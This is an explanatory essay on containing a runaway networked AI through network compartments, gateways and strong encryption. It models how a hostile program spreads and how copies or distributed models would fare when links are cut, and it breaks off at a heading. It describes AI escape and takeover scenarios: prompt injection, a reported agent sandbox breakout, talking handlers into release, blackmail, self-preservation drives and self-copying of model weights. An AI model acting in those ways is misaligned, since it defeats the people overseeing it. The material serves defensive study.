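# Separating computer networks and using strong encryption to limit a runaway AI

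## What is the proposal, and what is it meant to stop?

Separation and encryption are among the oldest tools of computer security. Separation divides a computer system into parts that can affect one another only at a few guarded points. Encryption scrambles data so that only the holder of a secret number, the key, can read it. A related technique lets the holder of a key sign a command, so that the receiving machine can check that it is genuine. Hospitals, banks and armies use separation and encryption to defend against human intruders.

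Over roughly the past decade, several writers on computer security and AI risk have proposed that network separation and strong encryption also be used to limit what an AI system could do if it escaped its operators' control. They worry about a runaway networked intelligence, which is a program or group of programs that acts across many connected computers against its operators' wishes and resists attempts to stop it. They assume that some component will eventually misbehave, so they focus on arranging the other machines to keep the damage from spreading, rather than on giving an AI good aims.

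### A hospital network

A hospital's network might include a database of patient records, radiology scanners, office computers used for email and invoices, and an AI agent that handles scheduling. An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions through software tools over many steps. This one reads messages from patients, looks up free slots, books them and sends confirmations.

Suppose first that everything is on one open network and that the administrators, to save trouble, gave the agent an ordinary staff login. The agent's reach, meaning everything it could read, change or command if it turned hostile, is then most of the hospital, even though nobody chose to give it that much.

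The agent could turn hostile even if it was built without defects. Krebs (2026), who reports on computer security, describes how AI systems are vulnerable to "prompt injection", in which someone hides instructions in ordinary language in material that the model will read, and the model follows them instead of its own safeguards. A patient's message about a missed appointment could contain such instructions. For this reason, Krebs lists careful isolation among the core tenets of securing AI agents.

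Suppose the administrators now divide the network into four compartments. A compartment is a part of a system or network that can affect other parts only through defined, guarded connections. Each permitted connection, together with its checks, is called a gateway. The gateway between the scheduling agent and the records allows one kind of question (is this person a patient, and of which clinic?) and blocks everything else. No gateway leads from the agent to the scanners. These limits follow the principle of least privilege, which gives each component only the access its task needs. The administrators also encrypt the stored records, keep the keys inside the records compartment, and set the scanners to accept only commands signed with a key that the radiology control desk holds.

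A hostile scheduling agent can still wreck the appointment book here, send patients to the wrong building, and query the records gateway about one person after another. The harm can be serious, as when a chemotherapy session is cancelled, but the agent cannot read a diagnosis or start a scanner.

The scanners also need their own compartment because it may not be possible to patch them. Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer and writer on security, points out that some medical systems cannot receive security patches because a patch would invalidate their government approval (Schneier, in *Click Here to Kill Everyone* (2017)). A machine with a known flaw that nobody may fix is best kept where few other machines can connect to it. The same essay gives two examples of intruders exploiting connections that nobody had considered. In 2013, intruders got into the retailer Target with credentials stolen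 from its heating and air-conditioning contractor. In 2012, a weakness in the journalist Mat Honan's Amazon account gave intruders access to his Apple account, which in turn gave them access to his Gmail.

### The argument in premises

Stripped down, the case for the defence runs as follows.

1. A runaway networked intelligence can do harm only through machines that it can reach.
2. Separation limits which machines it can reach.
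3. Encryption limits what it can read or command on the machines that it does reach, and on the lines between them.
4. Therefore a failure in one component stays local.

Premise 1 is close to a truism, since software cannot act physically on its own. Its weakness is that people can act for the software. The philosopher Nick Bostrom warned in 2003 that even an AI on secure, isolated hardware, able to communicate only by text, might talk its handlers into releasing it. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann (2017), in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, quote this warning and reply that they cannot rule it out but do not find that much human gullibility plausible. They suggest experiments to measure it. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Principles for new ASI Safety Paradigms*, are more concerned. They list blackmail and bribery among the likely methods of a superintelligence and would forbid it any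 unsupervised conversation with people, especially political leaders. The premise still holds if a system's reach includes whatever it can persuade people to do. A clerk who carries out any polite request from the scheduling agent then counts as an unchecked gateway, even though network plans don't show the clerk.

Premises 2 and 3 are factual claims, so they are the ones that need evidence. Separation fails to limit an intruder's reach if the barriers between networks have gaps, if the software that enforces them has flaws, or if staff keep adding gateways because their work requires them. Encryption fails to limit what an intruder can read or command if the intruder obtains the key, or is on a machine where an authorised user has to decrypt the data to use it.

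The conclusion also depends on assumptions that the premises don't supply. One is that the compartments fail independently. If the hospital's records, scanners and office computers all run the same operating system, which security engineers call a monoculture, one flaw may expose every compartment at once. Another is that the gateways are safe in combination. Schneier remarks that some vulnerabilities are hard to fix because they arise from the interaction of two systems that are each secure alone. Even a failure confined to one compartment can be harmful, for example if that compartment runs a power station.

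### A network that wakes up, and a program that spreads

Two quite different pictures of the threat circulate under the same name, and the defence fits one of them much better than the other.

In one picture the network itself becomes a mind. The neuroscientist Christof Koch gave it its most respectable form in a book of 2012, and Slate's *Could the Internet Ever “Wake Up”?* (2012) set out his case with replies from two sceptics. To be conscious, in the sense that matters here, is for there to be something that it feels like to be the thing in question. Koch holds that consciousness is a fundamental property of the universe, like mass or energy, and that a physical system has it if the system is complex enough and connected in the right way. What the system is made of is no obstacle. To show that the internet might be complex enough he multiplied the number of computers in the world, several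 billion, by the number of transistors in each, hundreds of millions. Five billion machines with two hundred million transistors each, for instance, gives

5 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10⁸ = 10¹⁸ transistors.

The human brain has about 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions where nerve cells signal to one another, so the internet is ahead by a factor of a thousand. Koch conceded that no single computer feels anything, but a single nerve cell doesn't either. A hundred billion of them together can feel pain and see blue, so it might already feel like something to be the internet.

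The philosopher Daniel Dennett agreed with Koch that the internet is the right kind of stuff, with the right sort of connectivity, to be the physical basis of a planetary mind. But he thought it "unlikely in the extreme" that the internet would have any sort of consciousness, because of how it is put together. The connections in a brain are deeply organised to serve particular purposes, and even human and chimpanzee brains, similar as they are, differ in architecture. Dennett doubted that a network people built for entirely different purposes would happen to share enough of that organisation. The physicist Sean Carroll said the internet may well have the computational capacity of a conscious brain, but brains went through millions of generations of natural selection, and he could see no comparable process that would lead the internet to become conscious.

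The sceptics have the stronger case, at least about the number. Koch says the wiring matters, but his multiplication leaves out connections. A warehouse of unplugged computers would get the same score, as would an internet split into a million sealed compartments. Koch told Slate that he loses no sleep over the possibility.

The idea also appears, with less argument, in *AIShield*, an undated programme of the Lifeboat Foundation, a group concerned with catastrophic risks. In it, Bach, Berleant and Potapov suppose that interactions among complex subsystems "within the internet" might create a general AI by accident, but they offer no mechanism and do not estimate the likelihood.

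If this picture were true, separation would be an odd remedy. The mind would consist of the whole network, so there would be no misbehaving component to wall off, and cutting the network would mean cutting the mind itself. Koch speculated that a conscious internet might experience a large power failure as something like pain. The novelist Robert J. Sawyer, whom Slate also interviewed, had already imagined something similar in *Wake*, in which a newborn web-mind feels a government sever a huge part of the network.

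In the other picture, a program running on particular machines copies itself to other machines or takes command of them. Akman, Tallinn and Werbos describe an early version in *InternetShield*, another Lifeboat Foundation programme: an AI that specialises in attacking many targets from a few sources and improves itself as it goes. They compare it to a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine without human help, and observe that a worm's virulence depends on how efficiently it takes over new hosts before someone shuts down the old ones. An AI could also command machines that are not able to run it. In October 2016 attackers used insecure webcams, video recorders and routers, which have very little computing power, to overwhelm Dyn, a company that many large websites depended on, and knocked Twitter, Reddit and Netflix offline.

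This second picture has moved from speculation into policy and news. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, assessed drastic responses to a globally distributed rogue AI, including a worldwide internet shutdown and high-altitude electromagnetic pulses. In July 2026, agents built on OpenAI's models broke out of a closed test environment and into part of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The intrusion can be described without a theory of consciousness: Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *How Do We Prevent AI Agents from Going Rogue?*, report that it took place over a weekend and involved thousands of actions. Dark Reading, in *When AI Agents Escape Sandboxes, Old Security Rules Apply* (2026), concluded that organisations should return to some of the oldest principles of security.

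### Conduct, and not consciousness

A gateway inspects requests, and if its rule is that no command may pass from the scheduling compartment to the scanners, it blocks commands from a thinking machine and a faulty script alike. Similarly, a program without the key cannot read an encrypted record, whether or not the program is conscious. So whether the defence works does not depend on who is right in the dispute between Koch and Dennett.

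Machines can also do harm without being self-aware, as the webcams used to attack Dyn did. In an essay summarised in *Are AI Agents Compromised By Design?* (Evron, 2025), Schneier and Raghavan argue that AI agents misbehave because they act on unvetted data, use unverified tools, and work in surroundings where other people are trying to mislead them. Bach and colleagues worry about machines becoming self-aware, but they also give an example of harm that doesn't depend on it, in which an AI with the uncontroversial goal of eradicating malaria might achieve it by eradicating all mammals.

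The definition also includes resisting attempts to stop it, which may not require an inner life. The researcher Stephen Omohundro argued that a capable AI would try to preserve itself simply because it cannot reach its goal once someone switches it off. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has replied that machines did not go through natural selection and need not have such a drive. Koch said much the same of the internet, which he likened to a newborn. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy consider both arguments speculative and plan for fierce resistance anyway. That is sensible, because barriers that hold only against a docile program are hardly worth building.

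Self-awareness does matter to whether it is ethical to treat such a system this way. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy concede that parts of their scheme might be unethical treatment of a sentient being, but they would confine it first and negotiate afterwards. Bach and colleagues would grant it rights equal to those of humans. This disagreement has no bearing on whether the confinement would work.

### Who has proposed it

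The argument has no single accepted source. Several people arrived at parts of it separately, with different adversaries in mind. None of them presents it as the three premises and conclusion above, which are a reconstruction.

Schneier came to the subject through the spread of cheap connected devices. In February 2016 he described the Internet of Things as one machine, with sensors as its eyes and ears, the devices that act on the physical world as its hands and feet, and the computers in between as its brain (Schneier, in *The Internet of Things Will Be the World's Biggest Robot*). He wrote that a machine that senses, thinks and acts is a robot, and that people were building one the size of the world without noticing. He said it would have no single mind, because corporations, governments and individuals would each control parts of it, and its behaviour would emerge from "millions of tiny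 goals". The essay proposes a political remedy, a government department of technology policy, and does not call for unplugging anything.

According to *Rise of the Machines* (2016), a press report from the RSA security conference in San Francisco, Schneier said in a talk that people need to start disconnecting systems, and that if they cannot control a fully connected world, they should not build it. He asked for systems that can fail sensibly and work offline. *Click Here to Kill Everyone* repeats the call for disconnection a year later, but only where society cannot secure complex systems to the level that their real-world powers require. The essay gives some alternatives to connecting everything. Devices could communicate only locally, designers could deliberately make systems that do not interoperate, and manufacturers could restrict a device to its one job so that it cannot serve as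 a general-purpose computer.

Schneier's essays need to be cited with caution in support of defences against runaway AI, for two reasons. They are mostly concerned with criminals, governments and careless manufacturers, and treat AI as one of the things that make the world-sized robot more capable. His recommendations are also in tension, because the same essay that recommends systems which do not interoperate asks regulators to enforce interoperability between manufacturers, as a check on monopoly. He guessed that connectivity would soon peak, as nuclear power had in the 1970s, and that people would then choose more carefully what to connect. So far there is little sign of this in the demand for AI agents that plug into other applications, which Krebs describes in 2026.

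Peterson and colleagues treat artificial general intelligence as the adversary, by which they mean AI that exceeds humans at all intellectual tasks. They argue that even if the first such system sits in an impenetrable box, knowledge of how to build others will spread quickly, and somebody will release one. That AI will then meet other computer systems, find their weaknesses and invent attacks on them. The only limits on it will be the mechanisms those systems use to enforce agreed rules for interaction, and these mechanisms depend on the security of the platforms they run on. In the hospital, the records gateway is such a mechanism. It is a program running on an operating system, which runs on a chip. If the scheduling agent can take over the operating system, it can get around the gateway's rules.

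The proposal is to secure all other computer systems against the AI instead of confining the AI itself. The authors therefore argue that a world safe against general AI would also be safe against ordinary cyber attack. They add that most of the methods, including security capabilities, have existed since the 1960s and 1970s, and that the difficulty is getting people to rebuild their systems on them. They consider the electric grid's software by far the most urgent upgrade.

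The word "only" makes the paper's thesis a strong claim, since the same paper lists restricting what an agent may do as one of six ways to keep its decisions in line with the wishes of whoever gave it a task. The other five are choosing which agents to admit, inspecting their internals, explaining the request well, rewarding cooperation and monitoring results, and each is meant to cover the weaknesses of the rest. But rewards and reputations are also stored on computers, and an AI that could rewrite those records would have little reason to earn its rewards. The claim that everything depends on secure platforms is therefore more plausible than it first appears.

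*InternetShield* overlaps with Peterson and colleagues in its technical recommendations. It recommends operating systems built around capabilities, more variety among the machines on the network so that a single attack gets less far, and the "splitting" of machines into isolated parts. But Akman and colleagues consider organisation most important. They propose national response teams that share reports of malicious activity and have the legal power to make internet providers shut it down.

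Wittkotter and Yampolskiy give encryption its largest role. Earlier papers, one of them by Yampolskiy, had argued that nobody can control or contain a superintelligence, an AI far more able than any human. They answer that those proofs assume safety features inside the AI's own code and a need to predict its behaviour, and so do not apply to measures in the environment where it runs. They name three requirements. The first is "an unbreakable encryption technology" with which humans can keep secrets and protect data from manipulation. The second is a set of hardware "watchdogs", security devices physically separate from a computer's main processor and operating system. The third is a standing ability to delete the AI from devices worldwide.

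The paper's plan for "unbreakable" encryption is mostly about where the keys are kept. It assumes an adversary that can modify any existing software, and such an adversary has no need to break a code when it can alter the encryption program and copy the key. The paper therefore proposes treating every key that a main processor has ever handled as compromised. Keys would be kept in dedicated hardware, called a key-safe, and a separate unit next to it would do all encrypting and decrypting, so that no key ever appears in readable form anywhere else. Even public keys, which today's internet publishes by design, would stay hidden. The paper acknowledges that this makes the scheme incompatible with the encryption that now protects web traffic, unless engineers extend those protocols. The design is untested, and the paper lists its companion pieces on the kill switch and on one of the watchdogs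 as unpublished.

Wittkotter and Yampolskiy are also much more pessimistic than the others. They tell defenders to assume that the AI is already in everything digital, including network cards and old thumb drives. In the hospital example, the agent would have crossed every gateway before anyone raised the alarm, leaving only the keys and the watchdogs as defenses. Peterson and colleagues instead picture an AI that still has to get through one defended system after another. How much it helps to separate networks depends heavily on which picture is closer to the truth, and so on how fast a program can spread through a divided network.

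## How much does separation slow something that spreads over a network?

Epidemiologists predict whether a disease will spread from the number of new cases each case causes. In 1991 Kephart and White adapted epidemiological models to computer viruses, according to the survey *Analyzing and Modeling Real-World Phenomena with Complex Networks* (2007). In a divided network, we can count compartments instead of cases. Let m be the mean number of new compartments captured from each captured compartment. If m is below 1, each round of captures is smaller on average than the last, and the spread dies out. If m is above 1, the spread can keep growing until few compartments are left to capture.

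### One hundred compartments

In a simple example, 10,000 machines are divided into 100 compartments of 100 machines each. Every compartment has five outgoing gateways, each leading to a different compartment. We assume that a hostile program that enters a compartment soon controls every machine in it, so only the gateways limit its spread. If it gets through any one gateway with probability p, it gets through an average of m = 5p gateways from each compartment it controls. Without the compartments, one break-in would give it control of all 10,000 machines.

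With p = 0.1, m is 0.5. The first captured compartment leads on average to half a compartment more, that half leads to a quarter, and so on:

1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1/(1 − m) = 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2.

The expected loss is two compartments, or 200 machines. In 59% of cases (0.9⁵) the program never leaves the compartment where it started.

With p = 0.3, m is 1.5 and the sum has no finite value. The spread may still fail early by luck. Call the probability of that q. Each of the five gateways out of the first compartment can come to nothing in two ways: the program fails to cross it (probability 0.7), or it crosses and the spread beyond later dies out (probability 0.3q). The whole spread dies out only if all five come to nothing, so

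q = (0.7 + 0.3q)⁵,

which gives q ≈ 0.32. The spread therefore has about a 68% chance of taking off. If the gateways lead to compartments picked at random, it then captures roughly 58 of the 100. The others survive because no gateway that the program can cross happens to lead into them from a captured compartment. Averaging over the lucky and unlucky cases, the expected loss is about 40 compartments. The gateways are three times as easy to cross as before, and the loss is twenty times as large.

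The steep relationship between m and the expected loss can also help defenders. If they start at m = 1.5, with five gateways per compartment and p = 0.3, they can bring m below 1 by reducing p to less than 0.2 or by using fewer gateways, even if the gateways remain imperfect. With two gateways per compartment and p still at 0.3, m is 0.6 and the expected loss is 2.5 compartments.

The number m determines how far a spread goes but not how quickly. At m = 1.5, a spread that takes off needs about eight to ten rounds of crossings to reach 58 compartments. This gives the defenders more than a week to notice if each crossing takes the program a day, but about ten minutes if each takes a minute. Gateways that only delay an intruder are therefore worth having, provided somebody is watching during the delay.

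### Where the assumptions fail

The calculation gives the program one attempt at each gateway. Suppose an attempt takes a week and the program can keep trying. If the defenders find and rebuild every captured compartment within a week, m stays at 0.5. If they take two weeks, the program gets two attempts, its chance of crossing a gateway is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, and m is 0.95. The formula then gives an expected loss of 20 compartments, a slight overestimate because in a network of only 100 some gateways lead to compartments that have already fallen. If they take three weeks, m passes 1.3 and the spread can take off. Slow repair has the same effect as poor gateways, and a defender who can't improve the gateways may still be able to speed up the repairs.

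A capable program could also learn from its successes, so that crossing the first gateway makes the second easier. The extreme case is a flaw that every gateway shares. Suppose that all 500 gateways run the same software, that with probability 0.1 this software contains a flaw which the program can exploit, and that without the flaw no gateway gives way. If the flaw exists, all 100 compartments fall, provided that some chain of gateways leads to each of them. If it doesn't, the program stays in the first compartment. The expected loss is

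0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 1 = 10.9 compartments.

The program still gets through each gateway with probability 0.1, as in the first example, but the expected loss is more than five times as large because the shared flaw makes the gateways fail together. The risk of a very large loss grows even more. There is now a 10% chance of losing everything, whereas with independent gateways the chance of losing more than ten compartments is under 1%.

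Ordinary testing would make the more dangerous network look safer. Suppose a tester as skilled as the program attacks the five gateways of a single compartment. The tester would get through at least one gateway 41% of the time if the gateways fail independently, but only 10% of the time if they share their software, so most organisations with shared software would report no breach.

Removing gateways, which helped so much before, does nothing against a shared flaw unless it cuts the network into pieces. Variety is the obvious remedy, and Akman and colleagues recommend it in their *InternetShield* programme, but its effect depends on how defenders arrange it. Suppose they mix gateways from two makers at random, and each maker's product has an independent 10% chance of a fatal flaw. The chance that at least one product is flawed is now 19%. A flaw in just one opens half the gateways, which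 makes m 2.5, and the program then usually takes most of the network. The expected loss rises to about 17 compartments, which is worse than with a single maker. If the defenders instead place both products one behind the other at every crossing, the program has to defeat both, and the expected loss falls to 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.99 compartments.

The model also doesn't account for what the compartments contain. In the hospital, losing two compartments is tolerable if they hold the office computers and the appointment book, but much less so if they hold the patient records and the scanners. The model also gives every compartment the same number of gateways, which is rarely true of a real network.

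### Highly connected hubs

The arrangement of gateways matters because the ones the program would succeed in crossing join the compartments into clusters. A cluster that contains a substantial share of all the compartments, however large the network grows, is called a giant connected component. A program that starts inside it can spread widely, while one that starts elsewhere soon has no new compartments to reach.

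Whether a giant component exists depends on more than the average number of connections, because connections lead disproportionately to well-connected places. A compartment with 20 connections is 20 times as likely to be at the end of a randomly chosen connection as a compartment with one. Write k for the number of connections that a compartment has, and angle brackets for an average over all compartments. In a randomly wired network with two-way connections, a giant component exists when ⟨k²⟩ is more than twice ⟨k⟩. For one-way gateways like those in the example, with as many leading into each compartment as out of it, the same reasoning gives

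m = p × ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩,

and widespread capture becomes possible when this exceeds 1. If every compartment has five gateways and p is 0.1, m is 0.1 × 25/5 = 0.5, as before.

If the same 500 gateways are redistributed so that ninety compartments have three each and ten hubs have 23 each, the average is still five. But ⟨k²⟩ rises from 25 to 61, and m becomes 0.1 × 61/5 = 1.22. A spread can now grow, even though there are no more gateways than before and they are no easier to cross.

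In *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks* (2001), the physicists Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani examined an extreme case of this effect. In their model, infected machines can infect their neighbours, recover, and be infected again. The contagiousness of the virus, λ, is the infection rate divided by the recovery rate. If all machines have about the same number of links, the virus dies out when λ is below a threshold of 1/⟨k⟩. The internet, they argued, is closer to a "scale-free" network, in which most machines have few links and a few have very many. In such a network ⟨k²⟩ keeps growing as the network grows and the threshold shrinks toward zero, so if the network is large enough, even a weakly contagious virus survives indefinitely.

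They offered this to explain a puzzle in real data. Records of 814 viruses from February 1996 to March 2000 showed that some kinds of virus had a typical lifetime of 14 months, although antivirus software usually appeared within days or weeks. Yet even the persistent viruses infected only a tiny fraction of computers. The model produces both results. In their simulated network, where machines have six links on average, the infected share at low λ is approximately 2e^(−1/(3λ)), or about a quarter of one percent when λ = 0.05. An ordinary network with the same average has a threshold of 1/6, so the same virus would disappear there.

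Strictly, a scale-free network has no threshold only if it is infinite. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani calculated in *Immunization of complex networks* that a finite one has a threshold that falls as the logarithm of its size grows. For the simulated network just described, their formula gives a threshold of about 0.072 with 10,000 machines and 0.032 with a billion. A virus with λ = 0.05 would therefore die out in the smaller network but persist in the larger one. Keeping its network small and separate from the internet thus helps an organisation even if it leaves the hubs in place, though dealing with the hubs would help more.

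The same paper compares two ways of protecting machines, at λ = 0.25. On a network without hubs, making a random 38.5% of machines immune eliminated the virus. On the scale-free network, the infection declined slowly as more randomly chosen machines were made immune, and in a large network it would vanish only when every machine was immune. Protecting the most connected machines first eliminated the virus on the scale-free network once about 16% were immune.

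The example of a hundred compartments with ten hubs shows the same thing on a small scale. To bring m below 1, defenders have to make about 19 compartments impregnable if they choose at random, but only three if they start with the hubs. They can find hubs without a complete map of the network. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014), a review of the field, describes a method in which the defender picks someone at random, asks that person to name a contact, and protects the contact. The contact is disproportionately likely to be a hub because hubs have more links. In the example, hubs are 10% of the compartments, but 46% of the gateways lead to them.

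Part of a hub's danger in these models comes from being able to infect all its neighbours at once. *Epidemic spreading and immunization with identical infectivity* instead treats every infected machine as equally infectious, however many links it has. Under that assumption, the share of randomly chosen machines that must be protected to stop the spread is the same on a hub-heavy network as on an ordinary random one, roughly 35%. This suggests that limiting how many connections a hub may open in a given time is an easier measure for hubs that nobody can make impregnable, such as the server that checks every staff login.

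These results come from models of viruses that spread along whatever links they find. An AI agent could study the network and target the hubs, so random protection looks even worse against it, and defenders shouldn't count on infection rates staying as low as they were in the 1990s.

### What cutting the links does to a distributed AI

The threshold model treats each captured compartment as a base for further attacks and doesn't account for whether the bases need one another. Copies of a worm can run independently, but a large AI model may be too big for one machine, in which case its parts must exchange data constantly to work. Cutting the connections might then disable the system even if defenders never find all the machines it occupies. How well this would work depends on how the system is divided up.

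A language model is a stack of layers, and the simplest way to spread it over several machines is to give each machine some of the layers. Each machine does its part of the calculation and sends the result to the next. Chen, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization*, ran a model of 30 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) this way on three gaming graphics cards, one each in Maryland, North Carolina and Pennsylvania. The links between them carried 331 and 76.5 megabits per second. Communication took 56.6% of the running time, compared with 17.8% when the machines shared a data centre, so separation cut the model's speed to a little over half.

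Much slower links would not have stopped the model from running. When the researchers restricted the links in a test cluster to 20 Mbps, the bottom of the range they give for home connections, their improved system still generated 67 tokens (word fragments) per second across 32 texts, or about two per second for each text. That is slow for a chatbot but fast enough for a program that can run overnight. The models in these tests are several years old and small by current standards, and a larger one would need more machines and more transfers. Tensor parallelism, a way of splitting a model so that several machines share the work inside each layer, does need very fast connections, and Chen and colleagues consider it unsuited to the internet.

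Commercial operators need far more bandwidth than this. *When Does Distributed AI Inference Need More Wide-Area Bandwidth?* (2026) gives calculated figures, not yet checked by measurement, for a 70-billion-parameter model whose work is divided between sites 1,000 km apart. Over a shared link of 10 gigabits per second (Gbps), the user waits 9.75 seconds for the first token, and the processors are busy only 12% of the time. At 400 Gbps, the wait drops to 1.38 seconds and the processors are busy 84% of the time. If the first token has to arrive within 40 milliseconds, no amount of bandwidth is enough for sites farther apart than the radius of a city, because signals take too long to travel. But idle processors are a problem mainly for whoever pays for them, so they would be less of a problem for a runaway system using stolen machines.

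Slowing connections is therefore a weak defence against a model whose layers are spread over many machines, but cutting the connections is a strong one. Each machine in the three-state experiment held a third of the layers, which can't produce a sentence on their own. A strict gateway might be almost as good as a severed link. The experiment sent 416 kilobytes between sites at every step, or about 13 kilobytes per token for each text. The gateway to the hospital's records could not carry that, because it passes only one kind of short question.

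Training a model across many sites takes more communication than running it. In the basic method, each site keeps a full copy of the model, learns from its own share of the data, and exchanges corrections with the others after every batch. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, puts typical home upload speeds at 60 Mbps. It estimates that training a model of 671 billion parameters this way at that speed would take about 5,000 years.

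Engineers have since greatly reduced the need for communication. With a technique called DiLoCo, each site processes as many as 500 batches before exchanging anything, with a small loss of quality. That alone would cut the 5,000 years to ten, and compressing the exchanges reduces the time further. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), from Google DeepMind, reports that a newer version trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 Gbps. In simulations, this version needed 0.84 Gbps between data centres, compared with 198 Gbps for conventional training. Anyone with an ordinary internet connection could help train the March 2026 model *Covenant-72B* (2026), which has 72 billion parameters, and an incentive scheme rewarded participants according to what they contributed. Its developers describe it as broadly competitive with conventionally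 trained models of similar size, but the comparison in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), a paper on the training method, includes models as old as LLaMA-2, from 2023.

Epoch AI concludes that bandwidth is unlikely to be the main limit on training over the internet, and that the greater difficulty is collecting enough processors. By the end of 2025, the largest such runs had used about a thousandth of the computation used for frontier models. The best comparison in Epoch AI's analysis for what a runaway system might manage is Folding@home, a project in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins. At its peak, it had enough computing power to train a model on the scale of GPT-4 in about 100 days. A program that captured as many machines and kept them connected for three months without anyone noticing could in principle do the same.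 The limits are looser still with dedicated fibre. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a feasible training run across 23 sites on a 4,800 km fibre network, although a runaway system could hardly build such a network in secret.

Cutting links should therefore be quite effective at preventing a runaway system from training a stronger successor on scattered machines, but less effective at stopping a run already under way on a few large sites. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a training method that continues when parts of the system drop out. In simulations of 1.2 million chips where hardware was deliberately disabled, a system divided into eight semi-independent groups did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 27% for conventional training. Google intends the method to protect against faulty chips, but it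 would work equally well if someone unplugged a group.

Each of those groups also holds a complete copy of the model. If defenders cut every connection, the groups can no longer pool what they learn, but each still has a working model.

### Copies that fit on one machine

The same difficulty arises, on a smaller scale, with any model that runs on a single computer. Epoch AI found that one top gaming card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the best in the world from 6 to 12 months earlier. The group warns that developers often tune small models to the tests, so the practical lag may be longer. Its data end in August 2025, but if the lag has stayed the same, a single card can now run the equivalent of a leading model from late 2025 or early 2026. Epoch AI estimates that larger models with published parameters have lagged the frontier by an average of four months since January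 2026, but many are too large for one gaming card.

A system of this kind needs a connection only long enough to copy itself. A model with 32 billion parameters, stored at four bits each, takes up 16 gigabytes, which takes about 36 minutes to transfer at 60 Mbps and about two minutes at 1 Gbps. After that, the copy needs no contact with the original. Until then, gateways can help, because 16 gigabytes would stand out in traffic from a compartment that normally sends short messages. But a program might not need to move its own parameters if the target can download a published model from the internet. It can also take control of machines, such as webcams, that could never run a copy. These machines are easier to defend against, because they become harmless to everyone else once the link is gone.

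Suppose an intruder has captured 58 compartments in the network of 100, and the defenders then close every gateway. If the intruder is a single large model spread across those compartments, it stops working. If it is a small model with a copy in each, the defenders now face 58 separate intruders. Each can still do damage inside its own compartment, but it can't coordinate with the others or capture more compartments.

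The gateways can't stay closed forever. At m = 1.5, one surviving copy has a 68% chance of restarting the spread when the defenders reconnect the network, and two surviving copies have a 90% chance. Before reopening the gateways, the defenders therefore have to find every copy or bring m below 1, and preferably both.

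## How are computer systems divided into compartments?

The example of a hundred compartments used p for the chance of getting through a gateway. In a real system, that chance depends on what enforces the boundary and how much hardware and software has to work correctly for the boundary to hold. Security engineers call that hardware and software the trusted computing base. A smaller trusted computing base has fewer places for a flaw, and people are more likely to be able to check all of it.

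### From one program to a whole building

The smallest compartment in everyday use is the process, a running program with its own memory. If the hospital's records database and a web browser run on the same computer, the processor looks up every memory address a program uses in that program's own table. No address the browser can use leads to the database's memory. The kernel, the part of the operating system with full control of the hardware, fills in the tables, so the trusted computing base includes both the processor and the kernel. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, says mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code, most of it in the kernel, and cites a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per thousand lines. He counts about ten critical exploits a year for Linux.

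Two processes with separate memory can still open the same files or contact the same machines. A sandbox restricts this by limiting a program's view of the disk, the network and other processes. The same large kernel usually enforces these limits. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system. An intruder who takes over that system still has to defeat the hypervisor, the program that runs the simulation, to escape. A separation kernel takes isolation furthest. It does little except keep the partitions of one machine apart and carry the messages the designer has permitted.

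Switches and firewalls divide a network into segments. Under a default-deny rule, they block every connection except those someone has explicitly allowed. A hospital that divides its network this way has to trust the firewall's software, the people who write its rules, and any machine connected to two segments at once, such as a technician's laptop.

A one-way link enforces separation physically instead of through software rules. It is typically an optical fibre with only a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. If the scanners send their logs to the office over such a link, no software flaw can let a command travel back along it. A link in the opposite direction lets updates in and no data out, which prevents theft but not an infection that arrives with an update. A one-way link also cannot carry anything that needs a reply, which rules out even the one query about patients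 that the scheduling agent is allowed to make. An air gap is the absence of any network connection with the outside. Its security depends on the people who carry memory sticks and laptops across it, and on the absence of covert channels, which are unintended routes for information.

Larger compartments have simpler but coarser barriers. An air gap around the whole hospital, for example, would leave the scheduling agent on the same side as the patient records.

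### Where a program gets its rights

The classic guide to drawing finer boundaries is Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which gives eight design principles. One is least privilege, the rule behind the scheduling agent's limits. In the paper's airline example, a reservation agent can book and cancel seats for people whose names he can supply, but only the boarding agent can print the passenger list, so a police request for the list has to go to the right level of management. Another principle, fail-safe defaults, is the idea behind default-deny firewalls, which block access unless somebody has granted it. Economy of mechanism means keeping designs small and simple, because normal use doesn't reveal unwanted ways in and people have to find them by inspection.

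Saltzer and Schroeder reported that testers had tried to break into many general-purpose systems of the day and had succeeded every time. They also noted that it is hard to determine what a user can reach. To find out whether O'Hara can read a file, one has to check whether he may change the list of people who can read it, whether he may change who controls that list, and so on. A component's reach therefore includes every right it could grant itself.

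Most operating systems still don't fully apply least privilege. They attach to each file a list of the users who may open it, and a program inherits all the rights of the user who starts it. When a receptionist opens a free document viewer, the viewer can read and delete every file that she can. Likewise, an AI agent with a staff login gets all the rights of that account, including those its task doesn't require.

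The main alternative to access lists is the security capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as "an unforgeable ticket" that proves its holder's right to use an object. Habitat Chronicles (2017), a software blog, traces the idea to a 1966 paper by Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn. A capability both names an object and grants the right to use it. Under access lists, a program can request any file whose name it knows, and the kernel then checks who made the request. In a capability system, a program cannot even request a file unless it holds a capability for that file. It starts with only the capabilities its creator passes to it, so an administrator builds up its rights from nothing instead of trying to remove the dangerous ones.

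### The confused deputy

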